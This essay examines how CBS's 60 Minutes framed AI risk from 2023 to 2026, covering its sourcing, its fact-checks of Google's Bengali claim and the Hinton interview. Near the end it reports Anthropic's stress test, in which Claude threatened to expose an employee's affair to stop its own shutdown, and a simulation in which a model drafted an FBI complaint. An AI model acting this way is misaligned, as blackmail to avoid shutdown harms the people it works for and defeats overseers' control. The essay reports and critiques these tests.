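# How CBS's 60 Minutes Has Framed AI Risk, and What Its Critics Say

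## The AI reports of 2023 to 2025 and who speaks in them

*60 Minutes* is a weekly newsmagazine that the American network CBS has broadcast since 1968. An episode consists of several edited reports, each led by one correspondent, who conducts the interviews on camera and reads the narration that connects the answers. CBS advertises the program as a mix of investigations, interviews, features and profiles of people in the news in the blurb attached to videos such as *What's next for AI at DeepMind, Google's artificial intelligence lab*. Penenberg, in the 2026 opinion column *Don’t race the machine. Drive it*, puts the audience at about nine million people with a median age above 65.

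Since early 2023, 60 Minutes has covered artificial intelligence many times, often featuring executives of the companies that build the most capable AI models. Critics say the program repeated company claims, alternated between wonder and alarm, and gave little time to researchers who do not work for the company being covered.

Some of these complaints concern framing, which is how a report's emphasis, wording and choice of people to ask suggest a way to see the subject. Sourcing is narrower and covers only whom a report interviews or quotes, and which organisations they belong to. Another complaint is about which dangers get attention. Present harms are damage AI already does, such as false information, bias, exploited labour or injury to users. Existential risk is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control.

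Sourcing is the easiest of these to check. The names in the table for the reports on Microsoft, Google and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton come from CBS's full transcripts: *The new world of AI chatbots like ChatGPT*, *Is artificial intelligence advancing too quickly?* (2023) and *"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton on the promise, risks* (2023). The names for the other two reports come from articles that CBS ran alongside the broadcasts: *What's next in artificial intelligence according to a tech visionary* and *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*. Such articles are condensed and may leave out people who spoke on air.

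| Date | Subject | Correspondent | Who speaks | Employer | Named outside critic? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 March 2023 | Microsoft's Bing chatbot | Lesley Stahl | Brad Smith, Yusuf Mehdi; Ellie Pavlick; Gary Marcus; Timnit Gebru | Microsoft (Smith, Mehdi); Brown University (Pavlick); none given (Marcus); her own AI ethics institute (Gebru) | Yes: Marcus and Gebru |
| 16 April 2023 | Google and its lab DeepMind | Scott Pelley | Sundar Pichai, Sissie Hsiao, James Manyika, Raia Hadsell, Demis Hassabis, Vincent Vanhoucke | Google or DeepMind | No |
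| 8 October 2023, repeated June 2024 | Geoffrey Hinton | Scott Pelley | Geoffrey Hinton | University of Toronto (emeritus); Google until 2023 | Hinton is himself a critic; nobody answers him |
| 20 April 2025 | Demis Hassabis | Scott Pelley | Demis Hassabis | Google DeepMind | None in CBS's article |
| 16 November 2025 | Anthropic | Anderson Cooper | Dario Amodei, Logan Graham, Joshua Batson, Amanda Askell | Anthropic | None in CBS's article |

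In thirteen of these seventeen appearances, the speaker worked for the company under discussion. Three of the four outsiders appear in Stahl's report on Bing. The complaint about independent researchers seems sound for these five broadcasts.

Counting names is a crude measure, though. It gives equal weight to Smith, Microsoft's president, who speaks fifteen times in the transcript, and Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on the harms of AI, who speaks once. It also treats a hostile interview with an executive the same as a friendly one. And it misses any critics who declined to appear or whose interviews were cut, because television crews record much more than they air and the transcript covers only what aired.

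CBS News posted some of the Gebru material missing from the broadcast as a web clip, *ChatGPT and large language model bias*. In it, she explains why large language models, the text-trained systems behind chatbots, have bias built into them. Her one answer in the broadcast is about oversight and does not mention bias.

### Microsoft and Google, six weeks apart

Microsoft had opened its Bing chatbot to a limited group of testers on 7 February 2023. Reporters, including Kevin Roose of *The New York Times*, soon got it to respond as an alter ego called Sydney, which produced threats and talk of stealing nuclear codes. Stahl went to Seattle to ask Smith about this. He told her that the engineers had fixed the problem within 24 hours. She explained to viewers that they had done so partly by limiting the number of questions and the length of conversations. Mehdi, who ran search at Microsoft, demonstrated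 the chatbot with milder questions about how to officiate at a wedding and whether an IKEA loveseat would fit in a Honda minivan.

Stahl then interviewed people who did not sell the technology. Pavlick, a computer scientist at Brown, tried ChatGPT, the OpenAI system from which Microsoft had derived its chatbot. She liked its explanation of the American debt ceiling, but when she asked about Stahl, it named the wrong network, crediting Stahl with twenty years at NBC. Marcus, a cognitive scientist, asked it for a news article about a politician's filibuster against a gun-control bill, and it wrote one even though neither the filibuster nor the bill existed. Gebru compared AI with drugs and food, whose makers must show what tests they have run and whom the product might harm.

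The edited segment then returns to Smith, who faces harder questions than he did the first time. Stahl asked him whether Microsoft had released the chatbot too soon and why anyone should think the benefits outweigh the risks. She told him she kept finding errors. The producers had found one too: Bing had offered, as a fun fact, that 3% of the ice in Antarctic glaciers is penguin urine, but penguins do not urinate. At the end, Stahl asked whether Smith would accept a regulator like those for airlines and medicines, a comparison close to the one viewers had just heard from Gebru. He said he probably would.

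The three outsiders contributed meaningfully to the report, and Gebru's single 86-word answer mattered more than its length suggests. But the two Microsoft executives speak 23 times in the CBS News transcript, while the outsiders speak 14 times. Pavlick has ten of those 14 turns, several of them only a few words spoken while she types, and Marcus has three. Gebru, who has the longest record of documenting harm, got the least time.

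Pelley's report on Google followed six weeks later. The two broadcasts had the same video editor, Warren Lustig, but different producers and correspondents, which suggests that each team chose its own sources. Pelley toured Google's campus in California and DeepMind's laboratory in London, where six named employees showed him chatbots, soccer-playing robots and protein research. Everyone who answers a question in the CBS News transcript works for Google.

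Pelley did challenge Google. When its chatbot, Bard, recommended five books on inflation, his team looked them up and found that none existed. He asked Pichai, Google's chief executive, whether Bard was safe for society, and objected that the company had released something it did not fully understand. Pichai replied that we do not fully understand how a human mind works either. A computer scientist or a regulator might have had a view on whether that comparison excuses the release, but viewers heard from neither.

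Opponents' views do appear, but other people describe them. Pichai described the sceptical view that these systems are "just algorithms" repeating what they have seen online. He also gave the view that they show emergent properties, meaning skills nobody trained them for, and recommended humility. Pelley mentioned unnamed employees who had quit over the pace of Google's AI rollout, some because they found it too slow and others because they found it too fast. In his narration, he placed Google in the "optimistic middle" between those who hope AI will save humanity and those who predict doom. Near the end, Pelley said "Critics argue the rush to AI comes too fast" without identifying the critics. Pichai spoke next, beginning with "But".

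This arrangement was weakest on technical claims. Manyika, a Google senior vice president, told viewers that one of the company's programs could translate all of Bengali after very little prompting. Outside researchers soon disputed this. Pelley had nobody on camera who could have challenged the claim at the time, though 60 Minutes had put three such people on air in March.

*60 Minutes* has also left sceptics unnamed outside its AI coverage. Bill Grueskin of Columbia University complained about this in *60 Minutes of Soft Soap* (2025), a *Columbia Journalism Review* column about the program's profile of the longevity doctor Peter Attia. The correspondent, Norah O'Donnell, said in voice-over that physicians including "a respected professor of public health" doubted Attia's regimen, but she did not name the professor or say what the doubts were. Attia brushed them aside, which was easy with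 no named critic to press them. Grueskin pointed out that a *New Yorker* profile had already quoted sceptics by name.

In both of the spring 2023 reports, however, much of the wonder and alarm came from the correspondents, and the company executives talked it down. Stahl referred to Sydney as "she" and asked Smith, laughing, whether he had killed her. Smith replied that he did not think she was ever alive, and that people needed to recognise when they were talking to a machine, though he did borrow Stahl's word "creature". Pelley told viewers that the humanity of a short story by Bard had come as a shock, and said to Manyika that the chatbot appeared to be thinking. Manyika answered, "There's nobody there." A count of speakers would not show that the executives were more sober than the correspondents about whether a chatbot has an inner life.

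### Where the present harms went

Hinton's work on neural networks underlies today's AI systems. He had left Google earlier in 2023, so he counts as an independent researcher, and he used the interview to warn about AI. The report therefore does not fit the complaint that *60 Minutes* relayed company claims. Its sourcing is still thin, because Hinton is the only person interviewed. Pelley mentioned Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, but neither speaks. LeCun had publicly ridiculed the idea that AI would take over. For illustrations, Pelley reused Google's soccer robots and Bard's short story from his April broadcast, noting that Hinton had no part in the soccer project. CBS aired this material again when it repeated the report in June 2024.

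When Pelley asked about risks, Hinton began with a present-day worry, a class of people left unemployed and "not valued much" because machines do their work. Pelley covered fake news, unintended bias in employment and policing, and autonomous battlefield robots in one narrated sentence. Loss of control got far more attention. Six of Pelley's questions in the CBS News transcript deal with it, from AI systems that rewrite their own code to why a machine would want to take over. Bias in policing was already documented in 2023, but the report told viewers only that Hinton worries about it.

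The criticism that *60 Minutes* neglected present harms is fair for that broadcast, but three other reports are evidence against applying it to the program as a whole.

On 24 November 2024 Stahl reported from Kenya on people who are paid about two dollars an hour to label data for AI systems and screen violent and sexual material. Those who spoke included Naftali Wambalo and other former workers of the outsourcing firm Sama, which had contracts with Meta and OpenAI, and the Kenyan activist Nerima Wako-Ojiwa. On 15 December Cooper reported on "nudify" sites, which use AI to turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude. He interviewed Francesca Mani, a New Jersey teenager targeted at her high school, and her mother Dorota. He also spoke to Yiota Souras of the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, and to Kolina Koltai, who investigated the sites for the research group Bellingcat.

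The third report, by Sharyn Alfonsi, aired on 7 December 2025, three weeks after the one on Anthropic. It covered Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented personalities. Cynthia Montoya and Wil Peralta described the death by suicide of their daughter Juliana, aged 13, who had confided in one of the service's chatbots. Shelby Knox and Amanda Kloer of the advocacy group ParentsTogether had posed as children on the service and recorded what the chatbots sent them. Mitch Prinstein, a psychologist who studies technology and adolescent development, spoke as an outside expert.

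The sourcing here is nearly the reverse of the Google report's. People who suffered the harm are the main speakers, advocates and researchers explain it, and no AI executive gives the main interview. The program did cover present harms as concrete as exploited labour, sexual abuse and injury to a child.

60 Minutes mostly covered present harms separately from long-term risks. The Kenyan workers, the teenagers and the parents appear in reports about a particular abuse, while control over future machines comes up in interviews with Hinton, Hassabis and Amodei. The CBS News article on Hassabis lists misuse by bad actors, loss of control and a race in which safety may slip, but it doesn't mention bias or the treatment of data workers.

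The separation was not complete. Stahl's Bing report is almost entirely about present harms, although its main interviewee is an executive. The CBS News article on Anthropic discusses spying by hackers who the company believes were backed by China, alongside job losses and worries about losing control of the model. But the evidence on the hacking comes from Anthropic, which detected it, and nobody in the article speaks for the hackers' targets.

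There is a practical reason to keep the subjects apart, since a report as long as the thirteen-minute Attia profile has room for only one. But as a result, the people worried about one kind of risk never have to answer those worried about the other, and an executive who talks about the next decade does not face a worker or a parent with a complaint about this one. The charge of neglect is fair for the Hinton report and, to a lesser extent, the Hassabis report, but not for the program as a whole.

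### Work, and a new team, in 2026

The program's report on AI and jobs, CBS News' *Artificial intelligence and the future of work* (2026), aired on 4 October 2026. An AI-generated double of the correspondent, Jon Wertheim, opened it by raising the end of civilisation, then turned to a "more immediate question", whether AI will take our jobs. Wertheim interviewed Clara Shih, a former AI executive at Salesforce and Meta. According to Newton (2026), in *How AI agents "radicalized" a top Meta exec into quitting her job*, she left the big technology companies to do something about the threat to entry-level jobs. He also interviewed Kim Herlihy, a trial lawyer in Columbus who has an AI version of herself critique her opening statements. A summary of the program's newsletter, *CBS News Says AI's Pace of Change Outstrips Anything in Modern Memory* (2026), includes a warning from economists, among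 them the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu, that unemployment could triple within a decade. It also includes the opposing view, from unnamed tech founders, that there will be no job losses.

By then CBS had replaced much of the team behind the earlier reports. Its parent company, Paramount, made Bari Weiss editor-in-chief of CBS News in late 2025. According to AP's *'60 Minutes' opens 59th season on CBS* (2026), Nick Bilton, a former technology columnist, then replaced Tanya Simon as the program's executive producer, Alfonsi and Cecilia Vega lost their jobs, CBS fired Pelley after a confrontation with his bosses, and Cooper chose to leave. Pelley, Cooper and Alfonsi had led six of the eight reports from 2023 to 2025, and Stahl had led the other two. The newcomers include the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat (Nover, *'60 Minutes' starts fresh following a summer of turmoil*, 2026), who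 closed the September season premiere with a commentary on AI.

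## Fact-checks of the Google and Hinton interviews

Within days of the Google broadcast on 16 April 2023, AI researchers on Twitter were criticizing one sentence from it. As an example of emergent properties, Pelley had said that a Google program "adapted, on its own, after it was prompted in the language of Bangladesh", a language "which it was not trained to know". Manyika followed with his line about translating "all of Bengali". Neither man named the program, but a CBS spokesperson later told The Daily Beast that it was PaLM, a Google language model whose technology went into Bard.

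A viewer could conclude from this that PaLM had never seen Bengali, that nobody had trained it to translate Bengali, and that nobody fully understands how it came to do so. Only the first claim is plainly false.

### How much Bengali PaLM had read

Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face who had co-led Google's AI ethics team, pointed to Google's paper on PaLM. According to BuzzFeed News, the paper lists Bengali as 0.026% of the training data.

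Bengali made up a small share of PaLM's training text, which *Searching for Needles in a Haystack* (Briakou, Cherry and Foster, 2023) puts at 780 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The Bengali share therefore comes to about 203 million tokens, close to the 194 million that The Daily Beast reported. Fox News gave the share as 0.006%, which fits neither figure. Even if an average Bengali word took up five tokens, the training text would have contained about 40 million words of Bengali, as many as 400 books of 100,000 words each.

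PaLM learned from this text by predicting the next token, which is also how it learned English. By the standard of Pelley's sentence, it wasn't trained to know English either. Briakou and colleagues also found evidence that a model needs such exposure. When they trained a smaller version of PaLM almost entirely on English, it could translate a little into English, but only from languages written in the Latin alphabet, and Bengali has its own script.

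The false sentence was part of CBS's narration, which Pelley read, so neither Manyika nor Pichai had a chance to correct it on camera. Manyika did not say on air that PaLM had no Bengali in its training data, and Jason Post, a Google spokesperson, told BuzzFeed News that the company had never claimed this. Google had published the PaLM paper in 2022, and checking it would have caught the error, just as a check exposed the books Bard had invented.

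### Whether anyone taught it to translate

Google said in its defence that it had trained PaLM on "basic sentence completion" in many languages, including Bengali, but not on translating or answering questions. Pichai had gone further when he demonstrated PaLM at the company's 2022 developer conference, saying that the model had "never seen parallel sentences between Bengali and English", meaning sentences paired with their translations.

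A month after the broadcast, Briakou and colleagues, two of whom worked at Google, published a search of PaLM's training data for such pairs. A language tagger first picked out every document, or piece of one, that contained a stretch of English and a stretch of another language. Another program then turned each sentence in those documents into a list of numbers representing its meaning and matched sentences whose lists were similar. Filters removed pairs that were too short, too unequal in length or nearly identical.

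The search found more than 30 million translated pairs across 44 languages, including 43,046 between Bengali and English. The exact number is uncertain, because the researchers checked the detection of mixed-language documents by hand only for French and warned that their tools may do worse in other languages. But Pichai's statement could be true only if nearly all of the Bengali matches were mistakes.

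The pairs came in with web pages, conversations and books; nobody at Google had added them to teach translation. The researchers call the effect "incidental bilingualism". To find out how much it mattered, they trained small versions of PaLM with and without the translated material. They scored the models' translations with BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely a machine's translation matches a human one. For French, German, Spanish and Italian into English, with no examples in the prompt, removing the translated material cut the score of a model with one billion parameters from 12.5 to 5.1, but that of a model with eight billion parameters only from 24.0 to 22.2.

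This trend supports Google's defence because it suggests that larger models depend less on translation pairs, and PaLM had 540 billion parameters. But the researchers did not retrain PaLM, and their small models could barely translate languages as rare in the training data as Bengali, even with the pairs included. Google's defence therefore holds only in the narrow sense that the company did not set out to teach PaLM to translate Bengali. The training data still contained tens of thousands of translation examples.

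Results in the same study can be used to check Manyika's claim about translating "all" of Bengali. On a test of 1,012 sentences from Wikipedia, PaLM scored 35.4 when translating from Bengali into English after seeing five examples, compared with 47.2 from French. It was useful for translating Bengali, but far from able to translate all of it.

When researchers asked PaLM to translate into Bengali, giving it no examples and labelling the languages in English, it answered in Bengali only 66.5% of the time. When they wrote each language's label in that language, the figure rose to 99.5%. Light prompting therefore worked in large part by showing the model which language to use. This fits Margaret Mitchell's explanation that a model trained on Bengali and prompted in it "will quite easily slide into what it knows of Bengali".

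### Whether the skill is a mystery

Pelley also said that how AI systems acquire unexpected skills "is not well understood". This claim is harder to judge, partly because researchers use "emergent" in several ways. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) collects several definitions, including the one Google used, a property that a model shows without explicit training for it. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) had defined it as an ability that larger models have but smaller ones lack, and so can't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller ones.

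PaLM's Bengali may fit both definitions. Briakou and colleagues report average scores for translating into English from a group of scarce languages that includes Bengali. With five examples in the prompt, the scores were 0.8 at one billion parameters, 6.6 at eight billion and 35.4 in the full PaLM. But the small models were also trained on much less text, and three data points are too few to tell a sudden jump from a steady climb.

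Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that such jumps come from how researchers score the models. One benchmark of three-digit addition shows how this could happen. It gave no credit for an answer with one wrong digit. A model with six billion parameters got 1% of the answers right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

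If a model gets each digit of a four-digit answer right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p⁴. As p rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the share of fully correct answers goes from 6% to 24% to 66%. The score seems to jump even though the underlying skill improves steadily. Quanta Magazine described how the jumps in addition became gradual curves when the three researchers gave credit for partly correct answers. "With bigger models, you get better performance," Schaeffer told Stanford HAI, but he saw no evidence of anything beyond that.

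Later work has left the question open. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) accepts that smoother scoring removes some jumps but finds that others remain. For example, when researchers train the same model repeatedly from different random starting points, the results can fall into two clusters, with some runs acquiring a skill and others not. The average over many runs can then rise gradually even though individual runs do not. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still lists translation from a few examples as an emergent ability but notes that researchers dispute how suddenly such abilities appear.

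Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, object to how AI researchers use the word "emergence". In physics, they point out, a property is emergent when a simpler description of the whole can replace a detailed account of its parts, as when fluid dynamics describes a flow without tracking each molecule. They think "learning" adequately describes most of what AI researchers call emergence.

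The argument about jumps matters less to Pelley's statement than it seems, because smooth improvement makes a skill easier to predict but doesn't explain how the network translates a sentence. Hinton told Pelley six months later that researchers design the learning algorithm but do not really understand how the resulting networks work. Gary Marcus, who disputed much else in that interview, fully agreed with this.

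Pelley was therefore right that there are gaps in understanding, but he chose a poor example, because much of the surprise about Bengali disappears once somebody looks at the training data. Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, had made this point in a blog post that Bjarnason (2023) quotes in *Google CEO peddles #AIhype on CBS 60 minutes*. She wrote that anyone who creates "ignorance about the training data" will naturally find the results surprising.

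### Who answers for the machine

Bender's larger complaint was about responsibility. Pelley had asked Pichai why Google "turned loose" a system it did not fully understand, and Pichai replied by talking about the human mind. AIwire's *Sundar Pichai Interview Stokes Debate on True Capabilities of AI Chatbots* reported that Bender called this reply a "rhetorical sleight of hand". She asked whether humans are something that companies turn loose on society.

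In her view, the comparison encourages viewers to see Bard as a kind of person they must live with or patiently train, rather than as a product whose manufacturer has to explain what it tested before selling it. She told BuzzFeed News that talk of mysterious properties also makes it harder to write appropriate regulation, and she wanted reporters to push back when executives talk this way.

This argument holds even if the mystery is real, because a company that cannot explain its product has more reason to show how it tested that product. Gebru had compared AI with drugs and food on the same program six weeks earlier. Pelley asked the right question but did not challenge the answer.

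The argument is weaker as an account of Google's motives. Pichai also told Pelley that society needed AI regulations, laws against abuse and international treaties, and said of these choices that "It's not for a company to decide". Bender could reply that calling for future rules is easier for Google than answering for Bard's flaws now. But she overreached when she tweeted that "emergent properties" was a respectable way of saying artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of mental tasks. Wei and colleagues used the term for particular skills, such as arithmetic.

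Margaret Mitchell accused *60 Minutes* of spreading belief in "magic" properties that served Google's public relations, and called the result disinformation, a word that usually implies intent to deceive. She also wrote that she suspected Google's executives "literally don't understand how it works", which would make it an honest mistake, though she thought they had an incentive not to find out. Nothing CBS or Google has published shows whether anyone intended to deceive viewers.

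Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, criticized the journalism. She hoped a journalist would review the whole segment as a case study in "how *not* to cover AI", The Daily Beast reported. She is also one of the three researchers who later objected to the word "emergence". Brian Merchant, then a technology columnist at the *Los Angeles Times*, complained that the program had not consulted a credible AI scholar or technology journalist, according to Fox News. None appeared on screen.

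CBS did not defend the sentence. It gave BuzzFeed News no on-record response, did not answer Fox News, and gave The Daily Beast a statement that only identified the model.

CBS had still not corrected the sentence by May 2024, thirteen months after the broadcast. A copy of the CBS News transcript stored that month includes Pelley's statement that PaLM was not trained to know Bengali. In an editor's note at the end, CBS says it edited the text "to accurately reflect the video above", but does not tell readers that the claim about Bengali is wrong.

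### Hinton's riddle and Marcus's objections

In the Hinton interview of October 2023, by contrast, critics mostly disputed opinions and forecasts. Hinton told Pelley that chatbots understand, are intelligent and have experiences "in the same sense as people do". He accepted that they only predict the next word, but argued that "You have to be really intelligent to predict the next word really accurately".

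Hinton then typed a riddle into GPT-4, OpenAI's most capable model at the time. In the riddle, the rooms in his house were white, blue or yellow, and yellow paint faded to white within a year. He asked what he should do if he wanted every room to be white in two years. GPT-4 told him to repaint the blue rooms and leave the yellow ones to fade, adding that painting the yellow rooms would waste resources. In his narration, Pelley introduced the riddle as a test to "prove" Hinton's point.

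Marcus, who had appeared in Stahl's report on Bing, responded with a blog post asking what *60 Minutes* had been thinking. He inserted his own lines into the transcript, as if he had been on a panel with Pelley and Hinton. In *What was Gary Marcus thinking, in that interview with Geoff Hinton?*, Downes copied the format and answered Marcus line by line.

Marcus called the use of the riddle confirmation bias, because Pelley and Hinton showed a success and none of the known failures. Chatbots had recently said that two kilograms of feathers weigh less than one kilogram of bricks, and had invented a vote that made Liz Cheney Speaker of the House. Downes replied that people make mistakes too, and that it was remarkable the systems got anything right.

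The two were arguing about different things. Pelley's word "prove" was too strong, but one correct answer to a new riddle is good evidence against the view that a chatbot can never reason. It is little evidence of how often the chatbot reasons well. Measuring that would take many riddles, including variants with the colours and times changed.

They also disagreed over what prediction requires. Marcus argued that somebody with a large enough database of Ancient Greek could do "a half decent job" of predicting the next word without understanding Greek. But Hinton's claim was about predicting the next word very accurately, and Marcus conceded that language models do more than look things up. Marcus also thought Hinton contradicted himself by saying that chatbots have experiences as people do but are probably not conscious. Pelley had asked about both experience and consciousness but did not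 follow up on the answers.

One of Marcus's complaints was unfair. He scolded Pelley for not checking whether Bard's story about the baby shoes was original, since the six-word version is so well known. Pelley's team had given Bard those six words as a prompt, and Pelley said in the April broadcast that people often attribute them to Hemingway.

Marcus's best point was about radiologists. In 2016 Hinton had said it was "quite obvious that we should stop training radiologists", because deep learning was improving so quickly. Marcus wrote that seven years later machines had not replaced a single one. Hinton told Pelley that AI was already comparable with radiologists at reading medical images, and Pelley did not ask him about the 2016 forecast.

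Downes defended the technology, noting that American regulators had cleared almost 400 AI programs for radiology by January 2023. But Hinton's advice was about whether to train radiologists, and he was wrong. That mistake was relevant to viewers about to hear another of his forecasts. CBS updated the narration when it repeated the interview in June 2024 but, according to its transcript, did not add the failed forecast.

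### What has happened since

The forecast that Pelley did air has held up much better. Hinton said that in five years AI "may well be able to reason better than us", a period that ends in October 2028. By late 2026, AI systems had solved open problems in mathematics that human experts had long failed to solve.

AI's results in mathematics bear out much of Hinton's forecast. Marcus's reply in 2023 that machines more intelligent than people were not "all that close" looks much less convincing now. But mathematics is only one kind of reasoning, and a computer can check a proof far more easily than a medical or political judgement.

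This does not settle whether the machines understand, because the two sides mean different things by "understand." Marcus denied that systems understand if they cannot reliably solve basic problems. By that test, better performance should eventually count as understanding. Hinton later answered in a talk that people make things up all the time too, and Marcus objected to that reply in *Deconstructing Geoffrey Hinton's weakest argument*.

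Krakauer and colleagues argue that performance alone does not show intelligence, since a calculator beats people at arithmetic without being intelligent. They say intelligence means doing "more with less", as a mathematician does when explaining many things with a few ideas. By that standard, judging whether a machine that solves a hard mathematical problem is intelligent would require examining how it reached the solution.

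Hinton's warning that AI might take over is the hardest of his statements to check. He called it a possibility, gave no date and added, "I'm not saying it will happen", so the fact that AI hasn't taken over by 2026 is only weak evidence against him. Marcus agreed that nobody can rule out a takeover, but said he was much more worried about people deliberately misusing AI. Pelley never asked Hinton which of the two dangers worried him more.

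## Promise and warning in the Hassabis and Anthropic reports

In 2025 *60 Minutes* profiled the heads of two competing AI labs. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind talked mostly about what AI would cure or provide, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic talked mostly about what could go wrong. But each also made many of the other's points. CBS News ended its article on Hassabis with his list of dangers and its article on Anthropic with Amodei's hopes for medicine.

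### Hassabis on AGI, disease and abundance

Hassabis told Pelley in April 2025 that AGI was five to ten years away, or between 2030 and 2035. 9to5Google noted that he had made this forecast before. Pelley's narration, which the Lifeboat Foundation's *Artificial intelligence could end disease, lead to “radical abundance”* reproduces in part, described AGI as having "superhuman speed and knowledge", while the CBS News article defined it as human-level ability. The audience could not tell which of these levels of ability Hassabis was forecasting.

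Hassabis also said that the end of disease could be within reach in the next decade. A DeepMind model had predicted the structures of 200 million proteins in a year, when mapping a single one could take years, and the work won him a Nobel Prize. He said that designing a drug takes ten years and billions of dollars on average, and that AI might cut the time to months or even weeks. But ten years is roughly how long it takes to get a medicine all the way to approval, and much of that time is spent on trials in patients, which faster design does not speed up. A drug researcher could have explained this, but CBS quoted none in the article.

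Hassabis's other large promise was "radical abundance", which CBS explained as the elimination of scarcity. The article does not cover who would own the abundance or what would happen to people's jobs in the meantime. Hassabis was still making the promise in February 2026, but by then he expected a turbulent transition first, according to Lichtenberg (2026).

Hassabis wanted leading companies and countries to coordinate against misuse, loss of control and careless competition. He also thought developers could teach AI systems morality much as parents teach a child. He was still warning of a "race to the bottom" among the labs in June 2026, at an event that the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) co-hosted. Since Hassabis runs one of the competitors, an obvious question is what Google would give up to slow the race. The article doesn't include that question, but Pelley may have asked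 it on air, because CBS left most of his questions out of the text.

Pelley tested Astra, an app that can see and talk, by showing it paintings that *60 Minutes* had picked. Astra identified them and made up a story about the woman in Edward Hopper's *Automat*. It was sensible of the show to choose the paintings itself, but people have written about *Automat* for decades, so the demonstration showed little about how Astra handles something unfamiliar.

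The article also repeats a mistake from 2023. According to CBS News, Hassabis's programs surprise him because they "are sent out onto the internet for months to learn for themselves". Developers collect text and images, decide what to keep, and train the model on the result. Hassabis comes closer to this when he speaks of what a system "picks up from the data". CBS's description leaves out the people who chose the data and, like the Bengali story, makes new skills look more mysterious than they are.

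Hassabis was more cautious about the AI of the time, saying that no existing system seemed self-aware to him and that AI could not yet come up with a truly new question or hypothesis. AI has since solved open problems in mathematics, which weakens his second point, although people had posed those problems.

The narration was less restrained. Pelley introduced Hassabis as "a genius who may hold the cards of our future", a reference to the poker game Hassabis had played to celebrate his Nobel. CBS reused most of the phrase in the headline *A tech CEO who may hold the cards of our future*. In the introduction, the program praises Hassabis in its own voice and treats his power over everyone else's future as a reason to admire him.

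### Amodei on jobs and on his own power

Seven months later Amodei told Cooper that he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and a few people making these decisions. When Cooper asked, "Who elected you and Sam Altman?", referring to the head of OpenAI, Amodei replied, "No one. Honestly, no one" (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*). He said this was one reason he had always called for regulation. Cooper's question was a good one, and it applied equally to Hassabis.

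Amodei also stood by a forecast that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. *Anthropic's CEO Says AI Needs More Regulation*, a response to the interview in the libertarian magazine Reason, called this very unlikely. It cited a Stanford study that found employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 6% between late 2022 and September 2025. It also quoted Robert Atkinson, the head of a technology think tank, who calculated that losing half of entry-level jobs over five years would equal only about six weeks of normal labour-market turnover.

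The Stanford figure is useful evidence that the losses were small by late 2025. Atkinson's comparison is weaker, because normal turnover includes people who leave one job for a similar one, which they can't do if that kind of job disappears everywhere. Reason also argued that new industries had absorbed the workers who left American farms, but that shift took generations, and Amodei said he worried this one would come faster.

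Amodei may have retreated since. Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, said in Amanpour and Company's *Doom Trolling* (2026) that Amodei was now talking about AI automating parts of these jobs instead of whole jobs. Newport was paraphrasing from memory, but if he was right, the change is large, because an office that automates half of each clerk's work may still employ every clerk.

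CBS gave Amodei's hopes less prominence than his warnings, but those hopes were as sweeping as Hassabis's. Amodei has said that AI could help to cure most cancers, prevent Alzheimer's disease and double the human lifespan. He imagined AI working with the best scientists to make medical progress ten times faster. At that rate, the progress expected in the 75 years left in the century would take seven and a half, which is within the "five or 10 years" he gave. The factor of ten is a hope, however, and trials in patients limit how quickly either man's hopes could be realised.

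### The blackmail test

The most alarming scene in the Anthropic report came from an experiment. Anthropic's researchers set Claude, the company's AI model, to work as an assistant at an invented firm called SummitBridge and gave it control of an email account. The emails showed that the firm was about to shut the assistant down and that the only person who could stop this, an employee named Kyle, was having an affair with a colleague. Claude wrote to Kyle that it would send evidence of the affair to the entire board unless he canceled the shutdown within five minutes.

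CBS News called this an "extreme stress test" designed to leave Claude with few options, so viewers were told that the researchers had built the situation. CBS also reported Anthropic's statement that almost all the popular models it tested from other companies had resorted to blackmail too. CBS did not report how often. "Resorted to blackmail" could describe a model that makes the threat once in a hundred runs or one that makes it nearly every time, and the second would be much riskier to use.

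The test is evidence that a model can make a serious threat when it has leverage and no other options. It does not measure how often such a situation would arise in an office. Anthropic said that it had made changes and that Claude no longer attempted blackmail when retested. This is encouraging, but passing a known test on the second attempt is weak evidence of how Claude would behave in a different situation, and Anthropic designed the test, changed the model and judged the result itself.

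CBS then confused the explanation by telling its audience that Claude "has no thoughts or feelings" and, immediately afterwards, that researchers had seen activity inside the model that they "identified as panic". Both could be true, since researchers can name a pattern "panic" because of the situations in which it appears, even if the model feels nothing. But CBS did not explain what the label meant or how Joshua Batson's team had arrived at it, and it gave no evidence for its statement that Claude has no thoughts.

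CBS News' web extra *Why Anthropic's AI Claude tried to contact the FBI in a test* was about Claudius, a version of Claude that runs vending machines in Anthropic's offices. In a simulation before the machines opened, Claudius had no sales for ten days and closed the business. When it noticed that a $2 fee was still coming out of its account, it drafted an email to the FBI. CBS wrote that Claudius "panicked". Logan Graham, who leads the team that looks for dangerous behaviour in Claude, said that it "felt like it was being scammed" and had a sense of moral responsibility. Cooper laughed and added "moral outrage".

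In spring 2023, the correspondents talked about chatbots as if they were people, and the executives corrected them. By late 2025, an Anthropic employee was talking this way himself, and nobody from outside the company was there to question it.

### Who gains from a warning

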